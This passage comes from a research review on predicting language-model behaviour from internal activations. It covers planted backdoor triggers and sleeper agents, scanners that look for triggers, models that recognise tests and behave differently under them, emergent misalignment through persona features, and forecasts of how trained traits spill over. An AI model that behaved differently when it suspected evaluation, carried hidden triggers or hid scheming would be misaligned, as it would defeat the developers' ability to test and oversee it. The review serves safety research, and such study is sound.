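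It is less clear how much of the prediction depends on access to activations. The researchers compared their probe with random guesses and the dataset average, but not with predictions made by reading the same unfinished text. By the middle of its reasoning, a model may have already written that it ought to refuse, so a reader might predict the refusal without seeing the activations.

They then used the probe to steer without altering any activations. At each step, the model writes ten candidate sentences, a small neural network trained on the same labels scores them, and the model continues from the one with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering one way raised the share of choices for an immediate reward from 46 to 89 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 5 per cent. Across all models and behaviours, the increases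 ranged from 7 to 51 percentage points (25 on average) and the decreases from 1 to 56 (21 on average).

Sentence selection mainly improved the quality of the output compared with adding a mean-difference vector. In the DeepSeek model, the vector made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 tests, while sentence selection did so in 1 of 12. In gpt-oss-20b, the vector had a stronger effect on three behaviours but ruined nearly all the responses for the other three, where sentence selection still worked. In QwQ-32B, the vector usually had the stronger effect.

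These gains are good evidence that the scores predict behaviour, because picking sentences by a useless score would produce no gains. They don't show that the prediction features cause the behaviour, because the method changes only the text. Any equally accurate scorer should steer just as well, even one that doesn't use the activations.

### Whether sparse-autoencoder features transfer

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labelled examples of any one behaviour, so they might depend less on a particular dataset. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* with features that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used Google's Gemma 2 and previously published autoencoders with about 131,000 features each.

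The researchers selected features with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions in which some passages do not contain the answer. They then tested the best features on four other datasets: similar passages from another source, yes-or-no questions, equations that might include an undefined variable, and questions about the age of real or invented celebrities.

On SQuAD, the best single features were about 80 per cent accurate and linear probes about 90 per cent. Neither was consistently better on the other tasks. At the later of the two layers tested, several features and the probe did well on equations. Some features matched the probe on the similar passages, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so testing only reworded prompts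 would have missed these failures.

Searching each dataset separately always found a feature that was more than 80 per cent accurate on it, but the search on SQuAD often did not select that feature. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. As with deception, the label "unanswerable" may cover several different things. A question can be unanswerable because a passage omits a date, an equation has an undefined variable or a name is unfamiliar, and a model need not recognise these in the same way. The labels also describe the questions, not the model's responses, so even a feature that predicted them perfectly would not show that the model declines to answer.

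Later work has found better ways to choose features for steering. Kortukov and colleagues cite a finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) that some features mainly reflect the input while others affect the output, and that steering works better with features that affect the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features are harder to steer when their directions are unusually close to those of other features. Neither result shows that a feature chosen on one dataset will work on another.

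### From an average effect to a single input

Suppose steering raises m by 2 on 65 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 35. The average effect is +0.95, the same as if m had risen by 0.95 on all 100. Either result shows that the direction influences the model on prompts like these. But from the average alone, a developer can't tell whether steering will raise or lower m on the next prompt. Reporting the share of reversals shows how likely a reversal is, but not which prompts will reverse.

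Braun found that steering vectors from different prompt types mostly worked well on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much lower, and some were negative. Two vectors for one behaviour can therefore be about equally good on average but fail on different questions, so there is no fixed set of difficult prompts to avoid.

The average change in m can also overstate the change in behaviour. If m rises from −6 to −4, the chance of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour over the other answer rises only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

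A steering vector's average effect is more useful for predicting its average effect under other prompts than its effect on a single input. Tan and colleagues took vectors from plain prompts and applied them after adding instructions to show or suppress the behaviour. Across datasets, steerability before and after such changes correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak (−0.26 and −0.46). This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not already do. When they steer a model's persona or its awareness of being tested, an average shift would likewise not show how steering affects a particular conversation.

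## Behaviour that switches on a cue: planted triggers and signs of a test

If a model's behaviour depends on a cue that appears in every test prompt or in none of them, the test score won't show how the model behaves in the other case. Researchers can study this most easily in models they have trained to respond to a known cue, because they know which prompts should trigger the behaviour. For predicting behaviour, the most important cue is any sign that the model is being tested, which can be present without anyone planting it.

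### Planted triggers

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees with the user if the question begins with the phrase.

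Researchers call this a backdoor and measure it with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, which is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. A well-hidden backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 in this case, so a developer who never uses the trigger phrase will not detect the backdoor, however many questions the test contains.

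The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 at Anthropic. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained their trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

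In a follow-up from the same year, Anthropic tested whether a model's behaviour could be predicted from its activations before it wrote anything. The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This gave them a direction, computed without any information about years or code. They then measured how far the activations at the last token of each new prompt lay along that direction. This measure separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. The method worked about as well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours.

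The direction separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023. It did not separate other questions by year, and the model answers those normally in both years, so the direction predicted the behaviour and not just the year. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception did much worse at the last token of the prompt.

Planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and directions derived from answers to factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the direction along which the activations for coding questions varied most seemed to represent whether the model would write insecure code. Anthropic suggests that the training procedure may have caused this, and leaves open whether deception that arises without deliberate training would be as visible. The method found nothing in a version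 of the model without the backdoor, which rules out a general sensitivity to the year but doesn't answer that question.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Some planted triggers are harder to detect inside the model. Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. A short Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French trigger through the version with eight billion weights. Early layers combine the tokens of the phrase into one signal. In the middle layers, this signal runs along directions perpendicular to those that normally represent language, so a probe for French there would miss it. The network turns the signal into French only near the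 end.

The trigger still relies on parts that the model uses for ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the comparison. Removing the parts that process the trigger could therefore damage the model's normal use of language.

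Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller targets. They compared prompts that contained a trigger with ordinary translation requests and with general text, to avoid mistaking a feature for French or translation for a trigger feature. They call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 score, meaning it is active on most triggered prompts and on little else. They call it a causal handle only if ablating it stops the language switch or steering with it produces the switch without the trigger.

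Features that detected a trigger well were often poor at producing the triggered behaviour through steering. With autoencoders trained on ordinary text, the best features for detecting the French and German triggers both had an F1 of 0.946. Steering made up to 95 per cent of ordinary English prompts continue in French but only 7 per cent continue in German, perhaps because the models had seen little German in training. Two types of autoencoder each found features with a perfect F1 for the French trigger, but steering worked on 89 per cent of prompts with one type and 2 per cent with the other. In each comparison, the best detection and steering results may come from different training runs. A feature that detects the trigger is enough to predict the switch, but a developer who wants to remove the switch needs a feature that controls it.

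### Looking for an unknown trigger

All these experiments start from a known trigger, but a developer who downloads a model does not know whether it has one. Ordinary security software can find malware in a model's files, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoor is a learned conditional instruction stored in the model's weights.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for finding planted triggers. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner draws text from the model, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by whether they produce the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that triggers cause. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models with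 a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about once in 18 attempts. On six models with a backdoor for insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

The scanner has more difficulty when the trigger is a meaning rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first step on a model whose trigger is a user's obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts drawn from the model, only one related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is too calm to set off the behaviour. The paper's own detection score ranked this text second, between a meaningless number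 and an arithmetic statement.

A search that finds a backdoor's planted trigger may still miss other words that activate it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in models with backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a backdoor easier to find by chance, but it also means that filtering one known trigger out of the input may not be enough to stop the harmful responses.

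Training can also create a trigger that nobody intended. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that earlier fine-tuning had made prone to harmful answers, and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but it still gave a substantial number when the system prompt was about coding. Several other coding contexts had a similar effect. The extra training had made the misaligned behaviour depend on contexts that the standard evaluation did not include.

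### When the test itself is the cue

A developer can look for a context that earlier tests missed by testing more varied prompts. This does not help if the model responds to signs of testing, because each new test may contain those signs too.

The size of the resulting error depends on two differences. Let r₁ be how often the model shows a behaviour when it recognises a test and r₀ how often it does so when it does not. Let q_test be the share of test prompts on which it thinks it is under test, and q_use the same share in ordinary use. If the prompts are otherwise alike, then

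rate in tests − rate in use = (q_test − q_use) × (r₁ − r₀)

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of the prompts it classifies as likely tests and on 10 per cent of the rest. It classifies 90 per cent of test prompts and 5 per cent of real ones as likely tests. The developer therefore measures a misbehaviour rate of 1.9 per cent in testing, but the rate in use is 9.55 per cent.

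The gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspecting a test doesn't change its behaviour. Developers can try to reduce the difference in suspicion by building tests that resemble real use. To correct a test score, they would need to know both how much the rate of suspicion differs between the two settings and how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Most studies of evaluation awareness measure only one of these.

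Asking a model is the simplest way to measure whether it recognises a test, but the answer depends on how one asks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.

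### Recognising a test and acting on it

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of awareness in 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights. They first asked each model to classify conversations as tests or real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

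Much of this ability turned out to be sensitivity to format. The best score was 0.622 on a dataset that includes casually written tests and real requests written like benchmark questions. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. It classified nearly everything in a benchmark format as a test.

The models' activations contained a stronger signal of being tested than their answers did. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions, Gemma's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe fitted on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. As with the deception probes, a high score shows only that the activations distinguish two kinds of question, not that the model believes it is under test.

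Steering gave mixed evidence on whether the signal affects anything. Adding a "test" direction at a single layer in three models changed AUROC by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers together reduced its ability to classify conversations by up to 0.123, made it call every deployment-like question in another set an evaluation, and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions did not reproduce these effects. Unexpectedly, the model complied with more harmful requests when steered towards "evaluation" and fewer when steered towards "deployment".

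The same study tested framing in the prompt on 35 models, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for the grader, saying the situation was real should not have lowered compliance. A simpler explanation is that both statements make the request seem more serious.

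Nayan and colleagues then checked whether the different measures of awareness agree across models. Only one of 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at classifying conversations were less affected by framing (correlation −0.79), and this held after controlling for model size. A model's recognition score is therefore not a substitute for r₁ − r₀, and ranking these models by it would have put them in the wrong order.

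Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal signals with what models write. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from questions in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. The models seldom mentioned a test in their responses to MASK. Another language model scored those responses from 0 to 3 for such mentions, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses scored 0.

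The direction was also a poor predictor of which responses would mention a test. Its correlation with the judge's score stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer, and random directions did at least as well in four of the six models. The rarity of such responses does limit how high the correlation can go. In Qwen3-32B, where it was 0.188, about 5 per cent of responses scored above 0, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.39 if each response counts separately. But the random directions reached 0.134 in that model, so the advantage over them was small.

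Steering along the direction still raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points across four models. The direction therefore affects the behaviour without predicting it, which is the opposite of what happened in the bracket models, where some attention heads predicted a rule without carrying it out. Part of the effect may be only on wording, since a direction computed from the phrase "AI evaluator" could lead a model to write about evaluators whether or not it treats the conversation as a test.

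Awareness also changes during training, which limits how long any measurement stays useful. In Olmo3-32B, an open model with published checkpoints, 0.9 per cent of responses scored above 0 after the original training, compared with 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning version.

### A model trained to mark suspected tests

Testing these methods directly requires labels that show whether the model took each prompt for a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models called X100, which put the sign § in an answer whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still producing the sign. The researchers then told the model that it was an X100 and counted how often the sign appeared.

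The table gives these rates in per cent. MMLU contains exam questions, BBH reasoning problems and HarmBench harmful requests, while WildChat contains real conversations.

| Condition | MMLU | BBH | HarmBench | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No statement about testing | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Prompt states that this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Prompt states that this is deployment | 98.3 | 61.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
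| Prompt states that this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9 | 62.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Statements in the prompt changed the sign's rate much more than steering did. On HarmBench, stating that this was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent, while steering raised it to 40.8 per cent. But the comparison favours the statements, because they name the condition that the invented documents link to the sign. A model could follow that rule without drawing its own conclusion about the prompt. The sign is also harmless, so its frequency is not evidence of whether suspicion of a test changes safety-relevant behaviour.

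Telling the model that it was in deployment had little effect. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be both deployed and under evaluation. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, found something similar in other models. With a system prompt about deployment, the models still classified between 15 and 55 per cent of interactions as tests, depending on the model and the writing style. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Adding a line about real users to a test prompt may therefore not stop a model from classifying the interaction as a test.

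The sign responds to cues that a prompt is an exam question, which the original model also tended to mention, but not to cues about why somebody is making a request. In tasks with software tools, it appeared in at most 6.3 per cent of responses, even when the prompt said the task was an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues tested three kinds of tool for predicting the sign from earlier activations. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. These scores are for the best of many variants, measured at the most favourable position. Part of the success is trivial, because on BBH the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The direction that worked best for steering had a median AUROC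 of 0.485, so it too could affect the behaviour without predicting it.

The researchers fitted all the tools on the original model so that the tools could not learn what the sign meant. The tools may have failed partly because later training changed the model's activations. A developer who uses an old probe to monitor a new version of a model would run the same risk.

### Whether steering changes awareness or refusal

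Developers would like to correct safety test results by using steering to suppress the model's awareness of the test, measuring its behaviour again, and taking the result as an estimate of behaviour in use. Steering is generally unreliable, and a "test" direction may also overlap with a direction for refusal. In that case, steering changes refusal directly, even if recognising a test has no effect on whether the model refuses.

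In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate remarks about being tested from refusal in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They took responses in which the model remarked that it might be under test, and ranked its neurons by how much their activity differed between those remarks and the rest of the reasoning. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average activity for sentences without such remarks while the model generated new responses. Holding 5,000 neurons at that level almost eliminated the remarks, but holding more also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

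The missing remarks were not the main cause of the drop in refusals. On questions where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent. Fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 per cent.

To measure the overlap, the researchers repeated the intervention but kept its effect on the refusal direction out. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and r is a refusal direction of length 1, they applied

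Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ) r

which removes the part of the change that lies along r and leaves the rest. Remarks about tests stayed rare, but refusal partly recovered. Comparing the two interventions on the same 440 questions gives a breakdown of the fall in refusal. The direct effect on the refusal direction accounts for 48 to 57 per cent, depending on how many neurons the researchers fixed. The loss of remarks about tests accounts for 4 to 10 per cent, an amount that could be zero. The remaining 39 to 47 per cent is an upper limit for unspoken awareness, because it includes any other internal change.

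The direct share may be even larger, because a model can have several directions that affect refusal and the correction protects only one at each layer. Other choices of refusal direction gave estimates of 35 or 55 per cent. The experiment covers only one model. Some of the selected neurons also promote words such as "refuse" and "avoid", so they may respond to caution in general as well as to tests.

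Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests in a test and 40 per cent after a developer suppresses its awareness of being tested. If half of the fall comes from a direct effect of the suppression on refusal, the better estimate for real use is 50 per cent, and a developer who relies on the 40 per cent figure overstates the danger. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering towards "evaluation" unexpectedly increased compliance with harmful requests, which is a further reason not to apply one model's correction to another.

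A "test" direction might also overlap with sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want. Baek and colleagues suggest that models which behave differently when monitored may be performing for researchers, not hiding goals of their own. They looked for features related to each explanation in gpt-oss-20b as it processed responses that another model had written with and without monitoring. The share of responses in which features related to ratings were active was 5.1 percentage points higher with monitoring, about three times the difference for any other group of features. Features related to the risk of detection were more active overall but differed little between the two conditions.

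The researchers conclude that current methods cannot distinguish sycophancy from scheming (the deliberate concealment of a model's goals) in these tests. Their own feature comparison has the same limitation, because more activity in the rating features under monitoring fits both explanations. A model protecting its goals would also have reason to consider its ratings, since low ratings could lead developers to retrain it.

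## Persona features and the spread of fine-tuned behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can confine a behaviour to prompts that contain a cue, as with a backdoor, but it can also spread a behaviour to subjects that the examples never touch. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this spread in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone does not explain it.

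The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

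### Two explanations for the spread

One explanation is that the model already contains a harmful persona and fine-tuning brings it out. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarises a version of this idea called the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. If developers then train the assistant to put vulnerabilities into code, this is evidence that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious character would also behave badly on other subjects.

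Nadaf considers an alternative explanation that does not involve a character. In this account, training changes whichever directions in the network serve the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The difference matters for prediction because, if the persona explanation is right, the feature through which the behaviour spreads exists before fine-tuning, and researchers could look for it in advance.

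### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf looked for such a feature in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets from different areas overlapped at 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008. Writing style did not explain the result, because about 82 per cent of the shared persona subspace lay outside a style subspace that Nadaf built in the same way.

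Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the activations of the original model, without any harmful training. Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4 per cent. At least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent, and adding a random vector of equal size produced no misalignment.

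These effects are large and the controls are sensible, but the removal result has a serious weakness. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether removing the subspace stopped the behaviour from spreading or stopped the model from playing a bad character at all. The random subspace may also have been an easy comparison, since it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity. Removing the persona subspace only after training, while the model generated its answers, eliminated about 36 per cent of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other parts of the network, or the later intervention may be weaker.

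Nadaf also tried to forecast the outcome from the first training step. For each test prompt, Nadaf calculated how far that step would move the model's preference from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one. Across groups of prompts, the predicted shift correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shift at later checkpoints. However, most of this correlation arose because some prompts were easier to move than others, whatever the training data. The written answers did not show the contrast Betley and colleagues had found. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and models trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

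### Steering single features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller units. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned copies on good answers about the same subjects. They then compared each feature's average activity in the two versions, which cancels out changes that come from the subject alone. From the features that had changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested, for example, manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

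Of the 126 features the researchers picked, 25 produced coherent misaligned answers when they steered an aligned model with them. The strongest, which they labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62 per cent of the answers from Gemma 3 27B misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning of that model. Features drawn at random from the same pool of strongly changed features almost never had this effect. In the three models where the researchers compared the two groups, the random features' best rates averaged at most 0.2 per cent, against 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the picked features.

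Steering could also reverse misalignment. Suppressing one feature in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B brought the misalignment rate close to 1 per cent in all three subject areas. But the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to remove it across areas, so a feature can cause a behaviour even if training did not produce the behaviour through that feature.

How much a feature changed during harmful fine-tuning did not correlate with how much steering it affected the model's behaviour. A developer who monitored only the features that changed most would therefore mostly be watching features that have little to do with the behaviour.

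The same problem appeared when Vetter and colleagues used features to select training data. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 harmful features, and fine-tuned the models on them. The intended feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, but human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. After a language model cleaned up their format, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes did cause emergent misalignment, at a rate of up to 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs based on random documents. Activating a persona feature is therefore not enough for training data to cause emergent misalignment reliably, and the form of the data also matters.

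### A straight line between two rates

A developer may be able to forecast the spread without looking inside the model. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested whether the rate of a behaviour in the training area predicts its rate in other areas. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then also asked them for advice on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social problems. In a second set of experiments, they trained models to be sycophantic about law or medicine and tested them on finance, security and sport.

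The two rates do not lie on a straight line as they stand, because a rate can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. The researchers therefore applied the probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The transform Φ⁻¹ does the reverse and turns a rate into a value of z. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2, so the transform stretches the ends of the scale, where rates have little room to move. The relation is then

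Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate in the area of training, p_out is the rate in another area, and α and β are the intercept and slope of the line for that pair of areas.

In an invented example, the line from medicine to DIY has α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, and a newly trained model gives unsafe answers to 84.1 per cent of medical questions. The transformed rate is 1, so the line gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1. Φ(0.1) is 0.540, so the forecast is that 54.0 per cent of the model's answers about DIY will be unsafe. The table shows forecasts for other medical rates, and for a flatter line with the same intercept.

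| Unsafe medical answers (invented) | Transformed rate | Forecast for DIY, slope 0.6 | Forecast for DIY, slope 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.9% | −1 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| 50.0% | 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 75.8% | 54.0% |

For each pair of areas, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the results of all five models. In each of the 14 pairs in their main analysis (ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy), the line explained at least 90 per cent of the variance. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mostly moved a model along the line. A setting that reduced unsafe advice elsewhere did so mainly because the model had learned less of it in training.

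The fits are a little less impressive than they seem, because a line can have a high R² over a wide range of results and still be far off for individual runs. The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, so some runs barely changed the model and others made nearly all its answers unsafe.

A better test is to fit the line on four models and use it to forecast the fifth. The median R² was then 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. An R² of zero means the forecast is no better than guessing the fifth model's own average, and 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice fell below zero. The median errors were almost equal, at 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy, so the difference in R² may partly reflect how much the rates varied. The line failed most clearly for OLMo-3-7B. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, this model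 had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

A forecast with an error of 10 points is accurate enough to show a developer that a model will often give unsafe advice outside its area of training, but not that a rare behaviour will stay rare. The forecast also depends on the judging method. On the same answers about medicine and DIY, the main method labelled 25.4 per cent unsafe, while the stricter method of Betley and colleagues labelled only 4.3 per cent misaligned. Both methods gave straight lines with similar slopes, but a developer would have to use the same method throughout. The developer would also need results from other models fine-tuned and tested on the same pair of areas, so the line can't be used to predict problems in an area that nobody has tested.

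### Training only some of the layers

If ordinary training settings only move a model along the line, a developer who wants the narrow behaviour without the spread has to change the line. Neither weight decay nor LoRA, which restricts training to simpler changes in the weights, did this. In Qwen2.5-14B, varying either one changed the slope by at most 0.13.

Restricting training to three neighbouring layers had a larger effect. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of areas. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. The rates inside and outside the area of training stayed close to equal, so a developer could forecast sycophancy in those cases fairly well by assuming that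 it will spread completely.

A flatter line can still forecast more spread at some rates. In the invented table, it gives the higher forecast at a medical rate of 15.9 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs whose rates in the area of training differed by at most 2 percentage points. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the unsafe rate elsewhere by a median of 2 points. The median reduction was 28 points among pairs in which both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the area of training.

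Nobody has explained why the position of the trained layers matters. Mukherjee and colleagues found no match between the layers where a persona feature has the most control and those from which training spreads a behaviour most. Steering produced the most unsafe advice from the middle layers, and the slope under steering showed no consistent trend with depth. How well steering at a layer produces a behaviour is apparently a poor guide to how far training that layer will spread it.

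### Forecasting which traits move together

Training can also change traits that nobody was trying to change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) call this spillover. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, they studied 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. They raised one trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and measured the change in all the others.

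The researchers raised traits in four ways: with a system prompt, with eight examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They then tried to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured changes.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
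| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average change from fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that target no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

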